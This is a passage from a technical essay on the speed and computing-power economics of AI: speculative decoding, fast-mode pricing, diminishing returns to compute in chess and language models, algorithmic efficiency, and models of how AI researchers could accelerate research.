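Another method is to keep the weights on the chip itself. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate. Each has 44 gigabytes of fast memory built in, according to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), and tokens pass from one chip to the next as they go through the layers. Keeping the weights on the chip avoids the slow transfer from separate memory, but built-in memory takes up a lot of chip area. An H100 has less than a fiftieth of the area of a Cerebras chip but comes with 80 gigabytes of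 separate memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23 Cerebras chips for the weights alone, and the memory left over limits how many conversations the chips can serve at once.

*Speculative decoding* saves time by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model can check them all at once because they already exist, as the tokens of a text do in training. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies the next token itself.

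The check does not change the quality of the output, because each token still appears exactly as often as if the large model had written the text alone. If the small model chose a token with probability q and the large model would have chosen it with probability p, the large model keeps it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. For example, if the small model chooses "cat" 60% of the time and the large model would do so 30% of the time, the large model keeps half of these choices. When it rejects a token, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model chooses too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall.

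Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing if those before it passed. One pass of the large model then produces an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens

If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the system generates text 2.8 times as fast. Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, because even an endless draft would yield an average of only five tokens per pass. The large model processes five positions to produce an average of 3.36 tokens, so it does about 50% more arithmetic per token. The extra work uses otherwise idle capacity when the batch is small, but takes capacity from other users when the batch is full.

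Smaller models are faster still. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports more than 1,000 tokens a second for a smaller version of an OpenAI programming model. Cerebras announced 2,000 tokens a second for K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned for speculative decoding. On hard problems, though, a smaller model may need more attempts or fail altogether.

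### Giving up throughput for speed

Steinhardt estimated that an operator who accepts k times less throughput from each chip can get answers k² times sooner. If each chip holds an m-by-m block of weights and processes a batch of about m tokens, its arithmetic grows as m³, but the data it reads and sends grows only as m². A chip therefore needs a large block to keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle while data is moved.

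If an operator divides both the block's sides and the batch by k, the arithmetic falls by a factor of k³, but reading and sending fall by only k² and so determine how long each multiplication takes. Each multiplication runs k² times faster, and the arithmetic units are busy only 1/k of the time. The model also needs k² times as many chips. With k = 5, the operator uses 25 times as many chips to write each token 25 times faster, and each chip's throughput falls to a fifth.

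Splitting each multiplication across more chips stops helping when fixed delays take up most of the time. Steinhardt puts the delays from memory and the network at one to two microseconds per multiplication, however small the blocks are. In his main example, 512 to 2,048 A100s share each multiplication and finish it in four to five microseconds, so these delays are already a large share of the total. At that speed, a model with 160 multiplications in a row takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token. This is nearly 30 times as fast as the 20 milliseconds calculated earlier, mostly because that calculation left each multiplication on a single chip.

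If a multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, with 3 spent on reading, sending and arithmetic and 1.5 on fixed delays, setting k to 5 cuts the first part to 0.12 and leaves the second unchanged. The total falls to 1.62 microseconds, which makes the system 2.8 times as fast, not 25 times as the k² rule predicts. No value of k could make it more than three times as fast. A slower system can gain more. If each multiplication takes 100 microseconds at first, setting k to 5 makes the system about 18 times as fast. The k² rule is therefore reasonable for a system set up for high throughput, but not for one that is already fast.

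### What the makers charge

AI companies now sell the same model at different speeds. Anthropic launched its fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard price. In September, OpenAI added an Ultrafast tier for GPT-6 Astra, which generates up to 300 tokens a second. It costs $300 per million output tokens, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), compared with the standard $50 listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

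The last column shows the speeds that Steinhardt's rule would predict if a price k times as high meant that the operator's throughput had fallen by a factor of k.

| Service | Price per token | Maximum speed | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 6 times | 2.5 times | 36 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast through the API | 6 times | 6 times | 36 times |

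All three are well below the prediction, but this is weak evidence against the rule, because prices also depend on demand and on how many suitable chips a company has. The price of Anthropic's fast mode on Opus fell from $150 per million output tokens on Opus 4.6 to $40 on Opus 5.5, with no change in the advertised speedup. On the newer Fable 5.2 it costs $80, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for programmers.

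At these prices, one fast agent costs as much as several ordinary ones. An hour of Ultrafast output at 300 tokens a second costs $324. An hour at 50 tokens a second and the standard price costs $9, so the same money buys 36 ordinary agents. By Amdahl's formula, the 36 finish a job before the fast one if less than about 14% of it is serial. An agent in Fast mode runs at 2.5 times the ordinary speed and costs as much as five ordinary agents, which puts the threshold at 25%. Both thresholds overstate the group's advantage, because each member must also read the shared material and exchange messages with the others.

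Buyers often get less than the maximum speedup. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers just over 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode, about 1.5 times the standard speed. A faster tier may also not shorten the wait before the first token, as Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says of its own tier. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of live measurements, shows a wait of 3.4 seconds followed by output at 47 tokens a second. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take 5.5 seconds, and generating the tokens 2.5 times as fast would save only 1.3 seconds.

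For longer jobs, the time an agent spends running programs and searching files matters more. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol at standard and Ultrafast speeds on a benchmark of professional tasks. Ultrafast writes tokens up to 14 times as fast but finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12% of the original time was spent on work that faster writing does not shorten. In that case, even a model that wrote tokens instantly would finish these tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard version.

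### Training as a chain of updates

Training is also partly serial. A model learns through a long series of small changes to its weights, called updates, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Within an update, many chips can process different examples at the same time and average the resulting changes. A larger batch of examples makes the direction of the update more accurate, but beyond some point more examples hardly improve it, and the updates must still be made one after another.

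In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described this with a simple formula. To reach a given level of performance with batch size B, training needs

updates = S × (1 + C/B)

examples = E × (1 + B/C)

where S is the smallest possible number of updates, E is the smallest possible number of examples, and C = E/S is the *critical batch size*. The table shows how the two trade off.

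| Batch size | Updates, as a multiple of S | Examples, as a multiple of E |
|---|---|---|
| C/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| 10C | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100C | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that each update takes the same time. Raising the batch size from C/10 to C takes ten times as many chips and makes training 5.5 times as fast. A second tenfold increase makes training only 1.8 times as fast, and a third shortens it by about 8%.

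The critical batch size tends to grow as a model improves, because the changes calculated from different examples become less alike, so more of them must be averaged. This lets large training runs use many chips efficiently. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, or roughly 94,000 updates.

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 how large a three-month training run could be. Above about 10²⁸ operations, moving data between chips would begin to waste much of their capacity. Above about 10³¹, the run would be impossible even if the developer accepted the waste. Larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers, would raise both limits.

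Latency matters more directly in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and learns from the results. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second. If each update had to wait for new attempts of that length, a thousand updates would take 23 days, however many attempts ran at the same time. Developers can shorten this by starting new attempts before an update is complete, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

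### Stalled clocks and the speed of light

Clock speeds rose a few hundredfold in the two decades before 2002, when Intel sold a 3-gigahertz processor. The fastest desktop processors now reach only about 6 gigahertz, mainly because of heat. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Until about 2005, each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, which allowed a faster clock. Below a certain voltage, however, transistors leak too much current when they are off. A faster clock also tends to need a higher voltage, so doubling the speed can take up to eight times the power. Two processors at the old speed do twice the work for only twice the power, so manufacturers added more processors.

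Processor clock speeds have stalled, but AI models have still become faster because processors spend most of their clock cycles waiting while a model writes a token. *LLMs can be faster* (2025) lists several ways to reduce the delay further, including hardware that computes with light, and argues that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought.

Delays in present systems are far longer than the minimum set by the speed of light. Light travels 450 metres in the 1.5 microseconds that Steinhardt allows for fixed delays, while neighbouring chips are often less than a metre apart. Most of the delay comes from memory, switches and the steps needed to send a message.

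A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* proposed giving every weight its own multiplying circuit, which would remove the need to fetch weights. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need roughly 300 square metres of silicon, as much as about 310,000 H100s. Laid flat, each of GPT-3's 96 layers would fill a square about 1.8 metres across. Light takes 6 nanoseconds to cross that distance, so a signal that crossed every layer in turn would need about 0.6 microseconds. The model could therefore write at most 1.7 million tokens a second, over 2,000 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast.

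Larger models would be slower. Another commenter calculated that a chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could travel a kilometre only 300,000 times a second. The first commenter replied that designers would use many separate chips, each with its own clock. Each chip could then run quickly, but a layer would still have to wait for signals from the previous layer. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances but make the heat harder to remove.

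## Measured returns to more computing power

Extra computing power is worth buying only if it improves the result. Researchers have measured this improvement in games, weather forecasting, oil exploration and AI, and have nearly always found diminishing returns. How quickly returns diminish depends on the problem and on the unit used to measure the result.

### How returns can fall

Let C be the amount of computation and y the result. In a *power law* with an exponent γ between 0 and 1,

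y = a × C^γ

and each doubling of C multiplies the result by 2^γ. If γ is 0.5, a hundred times the computation gives ten times the result. If γ is 0.05, a doubling improves the result by only 3.5%, and it takes about a million times the computation to double the result.

With *logarithmic* returns,

y = a + b × log₂ C

and each doubling adds the same amount, b. If b is 10 points, a thousand times the computation adds about 100 points, and a million times adds about 200. Results can also approach a limit, such as 100% on a test. If each doubling closes a tenth of the remaining gap, ten doublings close about 65% of it.

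### Rating points, odds and wins

Under the Elo rating system for chess, a player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 10^(D/400) points for every point the opponent scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that chess programs gained about 242 rating points with each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 points per doubling. The table shows how a program with more computing power would be expected to score against its original version.

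| Computation | Rating gained | Rating points per unit added since the row above | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 27 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 2.7 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 0.27 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The rating rises logarithmically with computation, so each rating point requires ten times as much computation in one row as in the row above. The odds follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies them by four. The expected score rises by 30 percentage points at first and by less than 5 at the end, because it cannot exceed 100%.

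All these columns describe the same games. The last tenfold increase helps little if someone needs to win only one game against the original program, but it helps much more if they have to play it hundreds of times and must lose very few games, since the share of points lost falls from about 6% to 1.5%.

AI researchers face the same difficulty, and they also have no agreed unit. Every degree Celsius is the same size, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size. Whether AI progress is speeding up or levelling off can therefore depend on the scale used to graph it.

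### Five fields over several decades

Thompson and colleagues collected records from chess and four other fields. They had to measure computing power differently in each, depending on what the developers had reported.

| Field | Measure of computing power | Gain from ten times as much | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | Arithmetic operations per second | 246 rating points | 49% |
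| Weather | Capacity of the US forecasting agency's computers | Error 0.33 °F smaller, three days ahead | 94% |
| Protein folding | Processors × speed × running time | 6.7 points out of 100 for accuracy | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Capacity of BP's computers | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In every field, steady improvement took exponentially more computing power. For example, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew by about 50% a year. The evidence is much better for some fields than others. The protein figure is based on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues examined reported how much computing they had used. The oil figure comes from one company and is adjusted for the easiest wells having already been drilled.

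They also fitted power laws to the same records and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The logarithmic curve fits better for chess and oil, the power law fits better for Go, and there is little difference for the other two. The records do not show which form is right, because the curves are hard to distinguish when the exponents are so small. For example, a thousandfold increase in computation raises a starting value of 1 to 1.41 under a power law with an exponent of 0.05, and to 1.35 under a logarithmic curve with the same initial slope.

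The exponents for chess and Go also depend on the zero point of the Elo scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponents without changing the result of any game. Forecast error has a natural zero, and its exponent means that ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 8%.

The share of the improvement that computing power caused is harder to measure. Programs and machines improved over the same decades, so a statistical comparison can attribute to the machines gains that came from better programs. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields test the effect directly, for instance by letting a forecast run for two hours instead of one before they buy a computer twice as fast. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a calculation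 that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, which IBM needed a supercomputer to reach a few years later.

### Chess programs against themselves

Chess programmers can separate the two causes by playing a program against a copy of itself that has less time to compute its moves. Doubling the program's time has the same effect as doubling the processor's speed under a fixed time limit, so these matches measure the gain from a faster machine.

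Returns should be roughly logarithmic because the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead. As in other exponential searches, each doubling of speed therefore adds only a fixed amount of depth. Good programs skip many positions, but the number they examine still grows exponentially.

In the early 1980s Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran matches between versions of their chess machine Belle that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Looking one move further ahead added more than 300 rating points at the shallowest depths they compared, but only about 120 at the deepest. Each match had only 20 games, and chance can easily shift the result of a match that short by 70 points. Ernst Heinz argued around 2000 that such short matches could not show whether the gains shrink with depth, and found in much longer ones that they did.

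Later tests with stronger programs gave similar results. Andreas Strangmüller doubled the thinking time of the program Komodo 9.3 eight times in a row. The first doubling added about 140 points and the eighth about 50.

Part of this decline comes from draws, which become more common as both sides play better. Suppose the program with more time wins 15% of its games, loses 1% and draws the rest. It wins 15 times as often as it loses, but its score is only 57%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 50 points. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, extra time cannot produce a large advantage over an opponent that already plays almost perfectly.

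### What a doubling buys in training

Developers of language models track the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average this over a large amount of text that the model has not seen.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this *scaling law* to the results:

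loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect model. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. Training computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one way to double it is to multiply both by 1.41. The loss is then 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.148, or about 1.912.

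The first doubling of computation lowers the loss by 0.024, which is 1.3% of the total but 10% of the part that training can remove. The typical probability of the right token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%. The second doubling lowers the loss by 0.022. Ten doublings in total, or about a thousand times the original computation, bring the loss to 1.78. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2024 and obtained different constants, which imply that the first doubling lowers the loss by only 0.018.

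### Small gains in loss, large jumps in ability

Models whose losses differ by only a few hundredths can differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of several OpenAI models on the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought. The company's models began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Over this range, the typical probability of the right token rose only from 37% to 47%.

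One explanation is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model makes an error in 5% of steps, independently of one another, it will hardly ever complete 100 steps without one. Halving the error rate three times changes this completely:

| Errors per step | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 53% |

The error rate falls smoothly, while the success rate on the whole task jumps from almost zero to more than half. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring produces many apparently sudden abilities in this way, and that the jumps mostly disappear when researchers give partial credit. The jump is still real for someone who needs a complete proof, because a partial one is of little use to them.

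The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and a model learns that skill, so that the probability it gives to the right token in those places rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than a fifth of what one doubling gives in the Chinchilla example. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as the loss nears its unknown lower limit. It also concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so a scaling law predicts a model's loss much better than its abilities.

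The loss misses other improvements altogether. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison between the loss of OpenAI's models and their scores on a general index of ability:

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored well below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their advantage came partly from a new method and partly from using more computation on each answer.

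### More computation for each answer

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a graph of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation per answer grew by a given factor, so returns were logarithmic over the range tested. Later that year, o3 solved 75.7% of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation. The gain was only 1.6 percentage points per doubling of computation, but the share of unsolved puzzles fell by almost half.

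Computation during training and computation during use can partly replace each other. Andy Jones tested this in 2021 with programs that played the board game Hex on small boards. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per move.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had solved the *unit distance problem*, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The question is how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. After checking the proof, OpenAI gave its models the same problem with different amounts of computation and plotted how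 often they solved it.

The success rate on a single hard problem may not follow the straight line seen on a whole test. If ten times the computation raised the success rate from 2% to 40%, the average computation per success would fall by half. Returns would be *increasing* over that range, and would diminish only as the success rate approached 100%. An average over many problems hides this, because different problems become solvable with different amounts of computation. OpenAI also chose this problem for the test after a model had solved it, so the curve is not evidence of how much computation a typical open problem would take.

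How far such curves continue depends on the training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving once they use more computation per task than they did in training from models that continue to improve. If trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, the earliest reasoning models, such as o1, would probably have gained nothing from using a million tokens, whereas some newer models would improve. Tillman calls this ability *compute extrapolation* and thinks AI companies began to master it only in the past year.

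Tillman describes a model's ability to use time beyond its training limit by its ceiling, the point where improvement stops, and its slope, the fraction of the predicted gain that the model achieves. If the curve up to the training limit predicts a further gain of 10 points and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5. The ceiling and slope probably vary by subject. A model can use extra time better in mathematics or hacking, where it can recognise partial progress, than in tasks where it cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

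### Cheaper algorithms

Better methods can produce the same result with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens in AI. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

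where b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same method and data. The average was 0.168, so a doubling of computation adds about 0.12 to a model's ability. With GPT-4's algorithms, reaching the level of GPT-5 would take nine doublings, or about 500 times as much computation.

Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. The training computation needed for a given level of ability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $500,000 in three years.

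The estimate is very uncertain. It depends on three families of Meta's models, which gave values of k between 0.12 and 0.20, and the yearly saving could be anywhere from none to 50-fold. A smaller k means that extra computation helps less, so better algorithms must account for more of the progress. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a much higher figure for how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. A commenter objected that some earlier models had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for poor methods, which makes their successors look unusually efficient.

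There may also be no single figure, because some algorithms help more as the computation grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the cost of a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. The switch from older networks to transformers seems to have been a change of this kind. A developer with only small machines would have seen little benefit from it, so part of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on having larger machines.

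In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further than Ho and colleagues, writing that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a fivefold increase in operations adds only 0.27 to a model's ability, about a quarter of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

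An outside review of Anthropic's internal data supports Kaplan on this point. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason, but warned that the acceleration might apply only to clearly specified tasks that a program can grade.

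### When the method and the machine improve together

In the formula of Ho and colleagues, better algorithms have the same effect as more training computation. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, of which 0.30 came from better algorithms and 0.25 from using about 4.5 times as much training computation each year. Achieving the same rise without better algorithms would require multiplying the computation by about 26 every year. Returns are logarithmic, but ability rises steadily because the combined input of computation and algorithms grows exponentially.

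This steady rise looks like acceleration when measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time people need to do them. Ho and colleagues found that task length is closely related to their measure of ability. An increase of 0.55 in ability makes the tasks about 7.6 times as long. Doubling training computation makes them about 54% longer, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.62. Returns to computation are therefore logarithmic in units of ability but diminish much more mildly in hours of human work.

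When Strangmüller gave a single chess program more and more time, the gain per doubling fell from about 140 points to about 50. Over six decades in which programmers also improved their programs, the gains stayed close to a straight line. Better methods may have compensated for the falling returns within each program. Something similar may have happened in AI in 2024, when the best models began to improve almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which gave developers a new way to use computation to get better answers.

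Logarithmic returns also limit what a developer loses by having less computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than one might expect. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, training with half the computation would set a developer back about two and a half months, and training with a tenth of it about eight months.

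These figures assume that algorithms would improve just as quickly on the smaller machines, which is unlikely because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to research computation raised to the power 0.45. Under that model, halving the computation available for experiments would slow progress in algorithms by about 27%. This loss would grow every year, unlike the one-off loss from a smaller training run.

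## Faster researchers and more researchers

Better algorithms come from research, so the pace of AI progress depends partly on how many researchers there are and how fast they work. A company can hire more human researchers, but it cannot make them think ten times as fast. If its researchers are AI systems, it can run more copies, run each copy faster, or both.

### Discoveries that need earlier discoveries

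In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, because progress has *serial causal depth*, meaning that many discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. A long series of such steps separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first.

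Yudkowsky uses the chip-maker Intel as an example from business. Intel could have doubled its research staff, though not easily, to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it did not. He inferred that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it had not yet made. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might instead have been waiting for discoveries from outside the company.

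A commenter on the forum post *Why AI may not foom* claimed that one clever person with 100 days would do better on most tasks than 100 clever people with one day each, and probably better than 1,000. Another commenter replied that extra days do not help with a problem beyond the person's abilities.

Yudkowsky also cited a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a World Team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. In a later footnote, Yudkowsky added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially. The game is also poor evidence about the effect of having more time, because both sides had about a day for each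 move. Kasparov's advantages were his skill and the fact that he did all his thinking in one brain.

Yudkowsky believed that science as a whole scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. The world did not seem to change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. He conceded that this was a judgement about many fields he did not know well. He considered that problems might be getting harder, or that discoveries might have to be made in sequence, but he thought it most plausible that human institutions waste much of the extra effort. Each scientist needs many years of schooling, and scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing. Funders may also overlook the best people.

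If the problems themselves cause the poor scaling, a large number of AI researchers would run into the same difficulty. If human institutions cause it, which is the explanation Yudkowsky favoured, AI systems could avoid much of it by copying a skill or a half-finished thought directly from one system to another. Large numbers of AI researchers would then look more useful, and faster researchers would have less of a special advantage over more researchers.

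He did not expect faster hardware to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion either. The serial speed of processors had hardly increased since 2004, and an AI could improve sooner by finding better algorithms or spreading to more existing machines than by waiting for new chips. He did expect very fast thinking eventually, partly because the first AI designs would probably take many more serial steps than they needed, and better algorithms could remove the extra ones.

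### A formula for the pace of research

Economists often describe research with a formula like this one:

growth in ideas = speed × N^λ × A^(−β)

N is the number of researchers, and A is the level they have reached, such as the efficiency of the best algorithms. Growth is the percentage by which A rises in a year. The exponent λ measures crowding, and a value below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises.

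The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. If every researcher works twice as fast, and their equipment keeps up, the same team does two years of research in one. Each researcher can still build on what the others found earlier, so the speedup adds no duplication. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers have the same effect as the original number working 10 times as fast. Matching a doubling of speed takes four times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and about ten times as many if it is 0.3.

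Speed usually costs more, however. At the prices given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, an agent that writes six times as fast costs as much per hour as 36 ordinary ones. With λ at 0.5, the 36 agents count as six, so the two purchases are equally good. Speed is the better purchase only if λ is below 0.5, which means worse crowding.

### Eighteen times as many researchers for the same progress

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which compared research effort with results in several industries. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace had come to take more than 18 times as much research effort as it did at the start. Across the US economy,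 research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. Growth per unit of research effort was halving about every 13 years.

These figures give an estimate of β/λ, because N^λ must rise as fast as A^β when growth is constant. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled a little more than four times, so β/λ is about 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 3. The two ratios measure different things, since doubling transistor counts is a much smaller achievement than doubling a country's productivity.

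We cannot estimate λ and β separately from growth records of this kind. The chip figures are consistent with extra researchers helping fully while chips become harder to improve (λ = 1 and β = 0.2). They fit equally well if half of each doubling in effort is wasted and chips become harder to improve only half as quickly (λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1). Yudkowsky's explanations differ in the same way, so the fall in research productivity does not show which is right.

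### When research speeds itself up

Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms can increase the research effort itself. Suppose a company uses a fixed number of chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so N rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for N in the formula gives

growth ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. If the company instead uses each improvement to make its researchers proportionally faster, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1 − β), so growth accelerates if β is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, if the first took a year.

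| What progress buys | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the team is fixed | 12 months | 19 months | 32 months | 51 months |
| More researchers | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months | 18 months |
| Faster researchers | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |

In the last row, every doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about five years and four months. Something would stop this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the limit for software at about 13 further tenfold improvements, or 43 doublings. They also say that training a new leading model takes about three months. Doubling times would soon shrink to that length, though companies can make some improvements without training a new model from scratch.

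The condition for speed also assumes that efficiency gains turn fully into speed, as they do when an algorithm needs half as many sequential steps. If a company has to buy speed with extra chips, at a price like that of Ultrafast mode, doubling its efficiency makes each researcher only about 1.4 times as fast, and growth accelerates only if β is below 0.5.

Progress in AI software can accelerate through more researchers only if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI and another estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that software research could sustain its own acceleration at about 50%. For computer hardware, they give a ratio of about 5, which agrees with the β/λ of 0.2 for the chip industry.

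If λ is 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 means that β is about 0.4, well below 1, the threshold under which faster researchers would produce accelerating growth. At this λ, they would do so for any ratio above 0.5, which includes most of the estimated range. Heavy crowding therefore weakens the case for rapid acceleration from more researchers more than it weakens the case for rapid acceleration from faster ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. All these estimates rely on past research, in which companies increased their computing power as well as their staff.

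### The limit of experiments

AI researchers usually have to train models with a new method to find out whether it works, and that takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several shortages a company may face: of people for the parts of research that AI cannot do, and of computing power for experiments, for running its AI researchers, or for training the resulting models.

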